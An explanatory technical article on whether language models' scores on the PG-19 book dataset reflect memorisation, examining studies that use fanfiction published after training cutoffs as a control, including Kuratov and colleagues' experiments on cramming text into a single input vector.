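# Fanfiction Published After a Model's Training Cutoff as a Control for Memorisation of PG-19

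## PG-19, training cutoffs and what memorisation means

A language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Researchers test it by giving it a passage and measuring how much probability it assigns to the words that actually follow. The passages mostly come from public collections, which are free and let anyone repeat the test, but the organisations that train models gather their text from the same places. A researcher who tests a model on a chapter of an old novel may therefore be using text from its training data. In that case, a good score alone does not show whether the model is good at predicting English prose or has memorised the chapter.

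Memorisation is a serious problem for PG-19, a public dataset of books from before 1919, because so many models have probably trained on it. One check is to repeat the test on text written after developers collected the models' training data. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much text one input vector can hold, used new fanfiction for this check.

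### The books and where they went

DeepMind introduced PG-19 in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes a model that keeps a compressed record of text it processed much earlier, and the usual test sets were too short to show the benefit of this record. Items average 27 words in the Billion Word Benchmark, which consists of single sentences, and about 3,600 words in WikiText-103, which consists of Wikipedia articles. Books in PG-19 average 69,000 words.

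PG-19 contains 28,752 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of works whose US copyright has expired. It includes only books published before 1919 (hence the name), to avoid trouble with international copyright, and leaves out short texts. The books total 11 gigabytes, with 28,602 used for training, 50 for validation and 100 for the final test. The test books contain almost seven million words.

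Memorisation was not much of a concern in the original design, because Rae and colleagues trained their own models on the 28,602 training books and scored them on the 100 test books. It becomes a concern when researchers use PG-19 to score a model that somebody else trained on whatever text they could get.

In 2021 EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, published the Pile, an 825 GiB training set whose 22 components include PG-19. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain that they included PG-19 because its style differs from that of modern books and because researchers already used it for work on long texts. They also repeated the components they thought were of high quality, so one pass through the Pile covers PG-19 two and a half times.

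According to the Pile paper, PG-19 takes up 10.88 GiB of the dataset, with an average document size of 398.73 KiB, which works out at about 28,610 documents. That is close to the 28,602 books in PG-19's training split and too few for the full 28,752. The Pile therefore probably contains only the training split, so it matters which split a tester samples from. A model trained on the Pile could still well have seen the 100 test books, because they are on a public website and the Pile also contains a large web crawl and another large collection of books.

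EleutherAI then used the Pile to train Pythia, a family of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pythia*. The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and everything about their training data is public. Even so, a PG-19 book in the Pile may not have been used in training, because the standard Pythia models trained on about 300 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens (pieces of text), leaving out about a tenth. If the two or three copies of each PG-19 book are scattered at random, the chance that all the copies of a given book were left out is about one per cent or less.

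Many other models share this history. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Wu Dao and Jurassic-1 among the models trained on the Pile. The makers of Jurassic-1 had not said so outright in their paper, but EleutherAI's researchers found out by getting the model to output training text, and the makers then confirmed it privately. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta's earlier Llama models were trained on Project Gutenberg. Ma and colleagues think Llama 3.1 was likely trained on similar sources, which is reasonable but unconfirmed because Meta has not released its training data.

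None of this has put people off the dataset. In 2026 researchers still used PG-19 wherever they needed long, continuous prose:

- *Jet-Long* (2026), on extending the length of text a model can handle, scores models on the 100 test books. The model gets between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens of a book and must predict the next 1,024.
- Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026), in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, studied models that keep learning while in use. They used PG-19 both to train models and to test them.
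- *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) concerns compression of the KV cache, the store of intermediate results that a model keeps for text it has already processed. It calls PG-19 "held-out book text" and the standard quality gate for such systems.

The books in PG-19 have been on the open web for years, so whether they are held out depends on the model. Memorisation probably distorts the cache study's results only slightly, because the study compares the same model with and without compression on the same passages, and memorisation should lower both scores. It could still hide some of the harm from compression, since a model that partly remembers a book from training needs its cache less.

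### Measuring prediction

Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (128,256 of them for the Llama 3 models), and training pushes up the probability of the token that really comes next. Cross-entropy measures how well this went. A token to which the model gave probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, and the cross-entropy is the average cost per token:

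H = (1/N) · Σ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Take a sentence that begins "The captain" and continues "lit his pipe." Count the full stop as a token, and suppose the model gives the four remaining tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Before training on the book | Cost | After training on the book | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lit | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| his | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| pipe | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1 bit |
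| . | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Average | | 2 bits | | 1 bit |

These numbers are invented. Most of the reduction comes from "lit", which a model that hadn't seen the book was unlikely to predict. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy. Here it falls from 4 to 2, which is equivalent to going from four equally likely tokens to two.

Perplexities from different papers often can't be compared directly because they use different units. The 2026 papers measure perplexity per token. Rae and colleagues got 33.6 per word on the PG-19 test books, which would be about 15 per token, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. Gao and colleagues preferred bits per byte of text because that measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens.

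Texts also differ in how predictable they are, which is a more serious difficulty. A loss of one bit per token could mean that the model memorised a passage, or that the passage is a standard licence notice. Gao and colleagues gave this as a reason not to compare a model's raw perplexity across parts of the Pile. The differences are large even within PG-19. In the cache study, perplexity over 20 stretches of book text averaged about 9.0, with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

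Cross-entropy is also still in use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should adopt it as a common yardstick for progress and for shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all scored on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase that it holds out of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Using private text deals well with the memorisation problem for its owner, but outsiders cannot rerun the measurement. The attraction of a public set like PG-19 was that they could.

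### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model knows this book" can mean at least four things.

Memorisation can mean that a book was in the training data. A book in the training data is called a *member*, and any other book is a *non-member*. Membership depends only on the data, regardless of what the model does with it.

It can mean *memorisation*, in which the model predicts or reproduces the book better than it could have without training on it. This is a comparison with an otherwise identical model that never trained on the book, and usually nobody has built one.

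It can mean that someone can get the model to output the book word for word, which is called *extraction*.

"Memorisation" can also mean that a test score is too high because the book, or questions about it, were in the training data. The presence of test material in training data is called *contamination*, and it can inflate a score but does not always do so.

A text can be a member without being memorised. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found a neat case in Pythia. They gave the 6.9-billion-parameter model the start of a list of medical abbreviations, and it continued with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and so on, exactly as in a passage that occurs once in the Pile. It looked as if the model had memorised the passage from a single exposure. Then the researchers loaded a copy of the model saved before training had reached the passage, and the copy produced the same words.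 The abbreviations in this list, such as SGOT, have standard expansions, so a model that has seen enough medical text can fill them in. The passage was in the training data and the model could recite it, yet that one exposure explained nothing. (This also means that successful extraction does not strictly prove memorisation, which is awkward for anyone who uses it as the test.)

Memorisation without extraction is probably very common. Suppose training on a novel lowers its cross-entropy from 3.0 to 2.7 bits per token. That is a big effect over a whole novel, but the chance of sampling a typical 50-token passage exactly is still only about 2 to the power of −135. The Stanford researchers found that a model needs a fair number of repetitions before it can recite a sequence verbatim. Weaker traces can exist after far fewer repetitions.

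Being able to recite a text may also give a model no advantage on a test. Some long-context tests hide a random number in a long document and ask the model to find it. If the document is *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the model may be able to recite every sentence around the number, but not the number itself, because it was added for the test.

Conversely, a contaminated test can give an inflated score even when the model cannot recite the material. Picking the right word or option requires much less memorisation than reproducing a page, and a slight memory of the source may be enough to move the correct answer from second place to first. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a set of English and French models, describes two ways test material can enter the training data. LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply a missing word, takes its passages from books, so a developer can train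 on the source without using the test itself. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, some of the questions and answers appear verbatim on the web. PG-19 is like LAMBADA in that its text comes from books, but in PG-19 the books themselves are the test.

### The idea of a comparison set

A tester of PG-19 would like to know how the model would have done on the same books had it never trained on them. For most models this is infeasible to measure, since it would mean training the model again without the books. The tester can instead repeat the whole measurement on a *comparison set*, which is a set of other texts believed to be unseen. The easiest way to find such texts is to look for ones published after the model's *training cutoff*, the date after which no text is supposed to have entered its training data. Ma and colleagues, for example, put the cutoff at December 2023 for the Llama 3 models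 they tested.

The reasoning is short. A text that did not exist before the cutoff cannot have been in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised it. If memory contributed to the result on PG-19, that contribution is missing on the new text, and the model should do worse there. In terms of cross-entropy, let D be the difficulty of a set of texts for a model that has never seen them, and M the number of bits per token that memory saves on the old books. The model then scores D(old) − M on PG-19 and D(new) on the new text, and the gap between the two scores is

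H(new) − H(old) = M + [D(new) − D(old)]

The tester wants to find M but observes only the whole right-hand side, so reading the gap as a measure of memory requires two assumptions. The first is that the new text is unseen, so its score contains no M of its own. The second is that the new text is otherwise comparable to the old, so the term in brackets is close to zero. For PG-19 and fanfiction, this second assumption is that stories posted online in late 2024 are about as hard to predict as books printed before 1919.

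## The study that compared PG-19 with new fanfiction

Kuratov and colleagues wanted to know how much text one input vector can hold, and PG-19 gave them long stretches of ordinary prose. Memorisation became a concern because the model could have produced the same striking result by recalling text from its training data instead of recovering it from the vector.

### Training one vector to reproduce a text

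Before a language model does anything else with a token, it turns the token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers (a vector) whose length is fixed for each model. The list has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. One embedding normally stands for one token, although it has room for many more. A vector of d numbers with b bits each holds d × b bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most log₂V bits. The number of tokens L that one vector could specify is therefore limited by

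L ≤ (d × b) / log₂V

For Llama-3.2-1B with 16-bit numbers, this is 32,768 / 16.97, or about 1,931 tokens.

Earlier methods came nowhere near this. They mostly trained an encoder, a network that reads a text and outputs a few vectors to stand in for it, and they typically managed no more than about ten tokens per vector without losing any of the text. Kuratov and colleagues suspected that much better vectors exist and that encoders fail to find them. They dropped the encoder and searched for a vector separately for every text:

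1. They froze the model, so that none of its parameters could change.
2. They put one new vector, filled with random numbers, in front of the text.
3. They ran the model over the vector and the text, and computed the cross-entropy of the text's tokens.
4. They adjusted the numbers in the new vector to lower the cross-entropy, and went back to step 3. They stopped when the model predicted every token correctly, or after 5,000 rounds.
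5. They repeated all this with longer and longer texts, and recorded the longest one that the model could still reproduce.

This is ordinary training, except that it changes 4,096 numbers instead of eight billion. Each vector works for only one text, and finding it can take 10 to 20 minutes on a GPU if the text is long and the model is large. The vector that encodes 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B also takes up more disk space than the text would as a plain file. The purpose was to measure how much a model can take in through a single input position.

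### Three measures of capacity

*Decoding capacity* is the longest text that the model can reproduce almost perfectly with the vector's help:

L_max = max { L : accuracy at length L > 0.99 }

Accuracy here is the share of tokens for which the model ranks the correct token first. At every position, Kuratov and colleagues gave the model the correct earlier tokens, whatever it had predicted for them. This is called *teacher forcing*, and it prevents a wrong prediction from affecting later ones. They tested lengths of 64, 80, 96, 128, 160, 192, 256, 384, 512, 768, 1,024, 1,280, 1,568, 2,048, 2,560 and 3,072 tokens. A capacity of 1,568 therefore means the model passed at 1,568 tokens and failed at 2,048.

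Decoding capacity mixes two things, because a model can guess many tokens of English prose without any help. *Token gain* subtracts those guesses:

C_tokens = (correct tokens with the vector) − (correct tokens without it)

*Information gain* does the same in bits:

C_H = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector)

Here H is the cross-entropy summed over the whole text, whereas the earlier formula averaged it per token. Suppose a model's cross-entropy on a 1,000-token passage is 3,000 bits, and it predicts 400 of the tokens correctly by itself. With a trained vector in front of the passage, the cross-entropy falls to 50 bits and the model predicts 995 tokens correctly. The token gain is 595 and the information gain is 2,950 bits.

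Both gains subtract the model's performance without the vector, which already includes any benefit from having memorised the passage, so memorisation adds nothing to either gain. Decoding capacity has no such subtraction, so memorisation should raise it if the effect is large enough for the model to decode the next length tested.

### Why memorisation was a rival explanation

A capacity of 1,568 tokens is roughly 1,200 words. The vector may store those words, or the model may have already memorised them, in which case the vector only has to identify where to start. That would use few of the 65,536 bits in the vector for Llama-3.1-8B. Picking one of the 28,602 training books in PG-19 takes about 15 bits, and picking a starting point in a book of 90,000 tokens takes another 16 or 17.

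Kuratov and colleagues thought it "highly plausible" that the models had trained on the PG-19 books. For the Pythia models, they could point to the Pile, the training data, which includes PG-19. Models of this size probably couldn't recite most of PG-19, but even partial memory would help, because the vector has less to specify wherever the model has partly memorised the text.

Their control was a set of stories from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a nonprofit website where fans publish fiction about characters and worlds that other people invented. They downloaded 21 stories by hand, each longer than 20,000 words and published after October 2024. The stories drew on Harry Potter, Star Wars, Transformers, The Lord of the Rings and other fandoms. They extracted the story text from the web pages and sampled passages that each started with a complete sentence. At every passage length, they used 50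 passages from the fanfics and 50 from PG-19. Because the 50 fanfic passages came from only 21 stories, some must share an author and a plot. Their description of the data doesn't name the PG-19 split they sampled from.

October 2024 is about ten months after the cutoff that Ma and colleagues give for the Llama 3 models, and years after the Pile. (A late posting date is good evidence that a story was unseen, though not perfect evidence.)

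For a third set, which also removed grammar and meaning, Kuratov and colleagues drew words at random from the top 100,000 in GloVe, a published English vocabulary. No model can have memorised these sequences, and knowing English helps a model only slightly in predicting them. It helps because a rare word can take several tokens, and the end of a word is easier to guess than its start. Kuratov and colleagues note that this may slightly inflate the capacities on random words.

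### The results

They ran all three sets on six models. These are the decoding capacities, in tokens:

| Model | PG-19 | Fanfics | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The random-word capacities are not on the list of test lengths, probably because Kuratov and colleagues set those lengths in words. Five of the six models have the same capacity on old books and new fanfics. The sixth, Pythia-1.4B, has a capacity one step higher on the fanfics, although its training data included PG-19.

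The gains are finer measures, and they also come out close. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model | Token gain, PG-19 | Token gain, fanfics | Information gain, PG-19 (bits) | Information gain, fanfics (bits) | Information gain, random (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.9 ± 11.0 | 70.9 ± 10.5 | 396.4 ± 46.0 | 378.1 ± 45.9 | 500.8 ± 38.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 81.3 ± 12.0 | 81.2 ± 11.6 | 431.4 ± 51.6 | 429.8 ± 46.2 | 630.4 ± 65.2 |
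| Pythia-1.4B | 158.0 ± 29.1 | 152.9 ± 28.0 | 792.8 ± 143.4 | 776.9 ± 132.5 | 1,108.2 ± 136.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 426.2 ± 79.2 | 449.6 ± 83.7 | 2,119.9 ± 364.8 | 2,213.8 ± 365.8 | 2,265.2 ± 498.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 720.3 ± 80.2 | 734.1 ± 85.0 | 3,292.2 ± 320.0 | 3,354.5 ± 344.9 | 3,382.6 ± 585.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,094.1 ± 127.6 | 1,071.8 ± 168.6 | 4,865.7 ± 546.6 | 4,768.9 ± 622.6 | 4,541.2 ± 758.6 |

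The gains on PG-19 and on the fanfics always differ by less than 6 per cent, and these differences are all much smaller than the spread between passages. Llama-3.1-8B has slightly larger gains on PG-19, while the two smaller Llamas have slightly larger gains on the fanfics.

Kuratov and colleagues found "no evidence that the models benefit from potentially having PG-19" in their training data. They write that performance "does not appear to be driven by direct memorization of the dataset" and that the ability to compress "does not depend on familiarity with specific texts or knowledge of natural language".

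The first statement is a fair report of the tables. The last one goes too far. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce twice as many tokens of prose as of random words, and knowledge of English is the obvious reason. What stays roughly constant for the Llama models is the number of bits. A token of a random sequence costs a model more bits than a token of a novel, so fewer of them fit. (For the Pythia models even the bits differ, with information gains 26 to 46 per cent higher on random words than on PG-19.)

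A separate experiment on PG-19 supports the idea of a limit measured in bits. Kuratov and colleagues took passages of many lengths and compared the cross-entropy of each one before and after training its vector. If a passage's total cross-entropy before training was below a threshold, which differed between models, the model reproduced the passage perfectly. Above that threshold, the vector reduced the total by about the same number of bits every time. Sequences of random words followed nearly the same pattern.

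The study reported PG-19 and random-word results for eight more models but did not test them on the fanfiction: Pythia-2.8B, OPT-1.3B, OLMo-1B, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and four sizes of Mamba, which has a different architecture. The memorisation control therefore covers only two model families. Pythia-2.8B is the most regrettable omission because it is the largest model in the study known to have been trained on data containing PG-19. It also behaved oddly, with a capacity of only 128 tokens on PG-19 and 141 on random words.

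An appendix has some numbers on whether fanfiction is as predictable as old books in the first place. Kuratov and colleagues ran ordinary compression programs on all three sets, and these programs cannot have memorised anything. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, so higher means more predictable:

| Method | PG-19 | Fanfics | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
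| zlib | 2.28 | 2.34 | 1.80 |
| bz2 | 2.46 | 2.56 | 1.94 |
| lzma | 2.28 | 2.33 | 1.86 |
| Huffman coding | 1.81 | 1.86 | 1.77 |
| Arithmetic coding with Pythia-160M | 6.77 | 6.73 | 2.83 |

The four ordinary methods found the fanfics 2 to 4 per cent more compressible. The last method, which uses predictions from the language model Pythia-160M, found the books more compressible by less than 1 per cent. Memorisation would shift the result in this direction, since Pythia-160M was trained on the Pile. But the shift is tiny compared with the spread between passages (0.75 for PG-19 with the last method), and ordinary compressors only detect repeated strings and common letters. They don't measure whether a plot or a turn of phrase is predictable.

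### When 99 per cent accuracy is not enough

The title of the paper describes cramming 1,568 tokens into a vector "and back again". In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text could be recovered from the vector. They repeated the method and then let the model generate freely using greedy decoding, in which it always takes its most probable token and feeds it back in as input. A user would need this to recover a text from its vector.

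It often failed completely. They report three sets of runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,568 tokens of PG-19:

| Accuracy with correct earlier tokens supplied | Wrong tokens per text, on average | Accuracy in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| 99.07% | about 15 | 0.4% |
| 99.72% | about 4 | 1.3% |
| 99.96% | less than 1 | 40.4% |

Even fifteen errors in 1,568 tokens can matter if they come early, because a model that starts with the wrong words goes on to continue a different text. The errors were concentrated at the start, and in the first set of runs the model got the first two tokens wrong every time. The 40.4 per cent in the last row has a standard deviation of 48.6, close to the largest possible for that average, so the model reproduced nearly every text either almost completely or hardly at all.

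Tarasov and colleagues trained the vector until the model reproduced the first token, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, starting each time from the previous vector. They stopped when the model could no longer reproduce every token so far within a fixed number of training steps. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average of 1,438 tokens, with a standard deviation of 380.

The paper's main tables give 100 per cent accuracy in free generation for this method, but an appendix reports only 68.5 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 70.5 per cent for Pythia-1.4B when the texts were actually generated. Training had stopped as soon as each correct token scored slightly higher than any other. Generating token by token changes the order in which the computer adds up numbers, and the resulting rounding differences were enough to put a wrong token first. Requiring a clear margin for every token solved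 the problem, but Llama-3.1-8B could then hold only 700 tokens.

None of this biases the comparison between PG-19 and fanfics, since Kuratov and colleagues used the same 99 per cent rule for both. But it does mean that a capacity of 1,568 is the length at which a model can predict a text token by token if each mistake is corrected before the next prediction. Some of the vectors may well have passed the harder test, because the researchers kept training each one until every token was right or they reached the limit on training rounds.

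Another experiment in *Progressive Cramming* bears more directly on memorisation. Tarasov and colleagues took SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that could hold 335 tokens of PG-19, and replaced all of its layers with random numbers, keeping only the parts that turn tokens into vectors and back. This should have removed whatever the model had learned about particular books, yet it could still hold 148 tokens. So a good part of this ability needs no memory of any book. The other 187 tokens depended on training, but that includes everything the model had learned about English, as well as any memory of particular books.

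They also counted how many training steps each new token needed. Tokens that were harder for the model to predict took more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.56 for Pythia-1.4B (1 means the two orderings match perfectly, 0 means no relation). This suggests that a memorised book should be easier to compress into a vector, since the model can predict its words better. However, when SmolLM2-1.7B could see between 128 and 1,024 tokens of the book before the passage, which should make the passage easier to predict, capacity rose only from 335 tokens to about 360, so a faint memory of the book might have no measurable effect.

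The measured capacity also depends heavily on how researchers train the vector, including the learning rate, which sets how far the vector's numbers move at each step. Kuratov and colleagues used a rate of 0.01. Tarasov and colleagues got 188 tokens of PG-19 out of Pythia-1.4B at that rate and 544 at 0.5. The Pythia capacities in the original study may therefore reflect the search for a good vector more than the model, and stopping that search too early could hide a small benefit from memorisation.

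### The second run on fanfiction

Tarasov and colleagues also used fanfiction and prepared the texts in the same way, but they wanted to "verify that our findings are not specific to a single corpus" and drew no conclusion about contamination. They ran the same models on PG-19 with the same settings, so readers can compare the results. In the table, "plain" is the token-by-token method and "restricted" is a variant that searches for the vector in a space with fewer dimensions.

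| Model and method | Tokens, PG-19 | Tokens, fanfics | Information gain, PG-19 (bits) | Information gain, fanfics (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, plain | 430.4 ± 64.9 | 564.5 ± 7.5 | 1,639 ± 188 | 1,255 ± 309 |
| Pythia-1.4B, restricted | 500.2 ± 74.8 | 619.5 ± 12.5 | 1,874 ± 283 | 2,083 ± 258 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, plain | 335.1 ± 61.3 | 486 ± 45 | 1,208 ± 162 | 710 ± 666 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, restricted | 957.4 ± 142.5 | 1,050 ± 72 | 3,271 ± 309 | 3,318 ± 659 |
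| Gemma-3-4B, plain | 213.6 ± 109.2 | 416.4 ± 22.3 | 783 ± 370 | −118 ± 1,241 |
| Gemma-3-4B, restricted | 697.4 ± 165.3 | 907.8 ± 90.8 | 2,141 ± 786 | 2,979 ± 801 |

The models held more tokens of fanfiction than of PG-19 in every row of the table and in six further runs with other variants. The difference ranged from 5 per cent to about 100 per cent. If memory of PG-19 had helped much, the models should have held more tokens of PG-19 than of fanfiction.

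The fanfic numbers look unreliable. They are supposed to be averages over 50 passages, but the token counts for Pythia and SmolLM2 look like averages over two. In the first row, the average of 564.5 and standard deviation of 7.5 are exactly what you'd get from one passage of 557 tokens and another of 572. All eight token counts for these two models (four are in the table) split into two whole numbers in this way, which would be very unlikely with 50 passages. The token counts also fit badly with the information gains. Gemma's information gain of −118 bits means that the vector made the passages harder to predict on average, which is very strange for a vector that is supposed to reproduce them perfectly. Until someone recomputes these figures, they are weak evidence about how old and new text compare.

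### Other work with new texts

Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, reused the fanfics for their original purpose, as natural text that the models had not been trained on. They asked whether a model can output a whole passage at once instead of token by token. The input is one trained vector followed by many copies of a second one, and the model has to produce the right token at every position in a single pass. The input doesn't include the correct earlier tokens, so there is no teacher forcing.

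With both vectors trained separately for each text, the longest passages that reached 99 per cent accuracy were:

| Model | PG-19 | Fanfics | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 128 | 128 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 167 | 128 | 92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 131 | 90 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 362 | 362 | 256 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 512 | 362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 724 | 724 | 512 |

Pythia-410M did better on PG-19 than on fanfiction, but when Mezentsev and Oseledets shared one of the two vectors between texts, the model reproduced 45 tokens of fanfiction and 32 of PG-19. They concluded that the source of natural text "doesn't seem to have any systematic influence" on the number of tokens.

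They also tested each model on its own continuations of PG-19 passages. Llama-3.1-8B reached 724 tokens on these too. A model's own writing should be fairly predictable to it, so one might have expected a longer passage to fit. Like the experiment with visible context, this hints that these capacities depend only weakly on how predictable a text is. The gap between test lengths may also explain the result, since they tested nothing between 724 and 1,024 tokens.

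Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, developed nearly the same one-vector method but tested it on a recent post from Sebastian Raschka's machine-learning blog. They cut the post into pieces and counted how many a model could reproduce exactly. With pieces of about 213 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 20, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 7, and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced only 1, although Kuratov and colleagues had measured a capacity of 512 tokens for the 1B model. An exact match is a stricter standard than 99 per cent, and Sastre and Rosá trained for fewer steps with a different learning rate. Their experiment confirms that a model can reproduce text that was probably not in its training data, but it doesn't measure how much memorisation would add, because it has no old books for comparison.

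Fanfiction has not become a standard control in this line of work. *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on storing a text in a few trained vectors, uses lists of random two-character keys and values for its main test. Random strings also rule out memorisation and are much easier to produce than a collection of new stories, but they can't show how a model handles prose.

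### A new novel against two famous old ones

*Llamazip* (Dréano, Molloy and Murphy, 2025) also used a story from AO3, and its result looks like the opposite of Kuratov and colleagues' result. The paper presents a compression program built around the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The program stores a token only where the prediction is wrong, and otherwise counts consecutive correct predictions. A text that the model has memorised therefore shrinks to almost nothing.

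Their new text was a novel that a user had posted after the release of Llama 3. They cut it to 441,034 bytes, exactly the size of their copy of *Frankenstein*. They also used *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and two academic books from 2024. Brotli, an ordinary compression program, serves as a check on how compressible each text is without any memory:

| Text | Compression ratio, Llamazip | Compression ratio, brotli |
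|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 40.32 | 3.23 |
| *Frankenstein* | 27.10 | 3.20 |
| New novel from AO3 | 3.77 | 3.43 |
| First academic book from 2024 | 3.95 | 3.56 |
| Second academic book from 2024 | 3.95 | 3.60 |

Brotli compressed the new texts slightly better than the classics, but Llama 3 compressed the classics seven to eleven times more than the new novel. Ordinary differences in style could not explain a gap that large.

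Dréano and colleagues also tried to weaken the model's recall by storing its parameters with less precision and limiting its context to the last 16 tokens. The compressed file for *Alice* grew to 12.5 times its smallest size, and the file for *Frankenstein* to 8.7 times. The file for the new novel grew by 19 per cent. These results are consistent with memorisation, but limiting the context also removed text that a model needs to recognise a passage it has memorised.

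They admit that they can't confirm whether either classic was in Llama 3's training data, and that the writers of the new texts may have used AI, which would make those texts easier for a model to predict. The doubt about training data hardly matters with ratios this high, because it would be very hard for a model to compress *Frankenstein* to a twenty-seventh of its size without having seen it. Any use of AI in the new texts would make the gap look smaller than it is.

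Both results can be right. *Alice* and *Frankenstein* are among the most copied books in English, so a model's training data may include them many times, in whole editions and in quotations. Most of the books in PG-19 are obscure. Kuratov and colleagues averaged over 50 passages from the collection, and a few famous books among them would barely change the average. Their method is also a less direct test of memorisation. Llamazip's file size depends only on how well the model predicts the text by itself, which memorisation improves, while a trained vector can make up for whatever the model hasn't memorised.

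## What similar scores on old and new texts can show

Kuratov and colleagues got nearly the same results on old books and new fanfiction, and concluded that memorisation hardly mattered. But the results could also be similar if the books were harder than the fanfiction and the models had memorised enough of them to make up the difference.

### One gap and two unknowns

The gap between the two scores combines the benefit of memory, M, with any difference in difficulty. Here are four invented cases, in bits per token:

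| Case | Difficulty of old books | Saved by memory | Score on old books | Score on new stories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, equal difficulty | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Memory, old books harder | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Memory, equal difficulty | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| No memory, new stories harder | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.3 |

A tester sees only the last three columns, so the first two cases look identical, as do the last two. The gap can be zero with any amount of memorisation if the old prose is harder by the same amount, and it can be positive without any memorisation.

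An accidental tie is also less of a coincidence than it sounds, because harder text leaves more for a model to memorise. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with synthetic job applications. Each applicant had a portal number, computed by a hidden rule from details in their file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorised almost none of the numbers when they did best on unseen applicants. They memorised more when the rule was too hard to learn. If old prose is hard to predict, training on it probably saves more bits too, so difficulty and memorisation push the gap between old and new scores in opposite directions.

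In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) show that a simple difference in scores between seen and unseen texts measures memorisation only if both sets come from the same distribution and the training texts are chosen at random. They warn that even ordinary validation sets can fail to meet these conditions, for instance when developers remove duplicates from the training data but not from the validation data. With PG-19 and fanfiction, publication date determined which texts could be in the training data, so any change in English fiction over the intervening century can contribute to the difference in scores.

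### How memory would change each measurement

Memory lowers cross-entropy directly. Its effect on the capacity of a vector is less direct. Since one vector supplies a roughly fixed number of bits, the capacity in tokens is about

L ≈ C_H / h

where C_H is the information gain and h is the number of bits per token that the model needs without the vector. For Llama-3.1-8B on PG-19 this gives h ≈ 4,866 / 1,568, or about 3.1 bits. (The true capacity could be anywhere from 1,568 up to the next length tested, 2,048, so h could be as low as 2.4.)

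Now suppose that memory of PG-19 saves this model 0.3 bits per token, so that an equally hard unseen book would need 3.4. Suppose also that the model guesses 29 per cent of the tokens without help in the remembered book and 25 per cent in the unseen one. These three figures are invented, and the rest follows from them:

| | Unseen book | Remembered book | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per token without the vector | 3.4 | 3.1 | −9% |
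| Information gain (bits) | 4,866 | 4,866 | none |
| Capacity (tokens) | 1,431 | 1,570 | +10% |
| Token gain | 1,073 | 1,114 | +4% |

Information gain stays the same because the vector supplies fewer bits per token but covers more tokens. Token gain rises only a little because, although the passage is longer, the model also guesses more of it unaided. With slightly different guesses, it would not rise at all. So the study's near-equal information gains, which look like its most precise evidence, are to be expected with or without memorisation.

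Information gain could detect one kind of memorisation. A model might have memorised a page but fail to recognise it from the first few words. The vector could then help identify the page, and the resulting improvement in prediction would count as information gain. But the model always receives the correct earlier tokens, so after a sentence or two it can usually recognise a page it has memorised well. This help would therefore matter mainly at the start of a passage.

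Memorisation affects capacity in tokens, but Kuratov and colleagues measured capacity in large steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, the next length after 1,568 tokens is 2,048, so a rise of up to 31 per cent could go undetected. Memorisation would have to cut the model's 3.1 bits per token by about 0.7 to guarantee a move up a step. For Llama-3.2-1B the step is 50 per cent, from 512 to 768 tokens.

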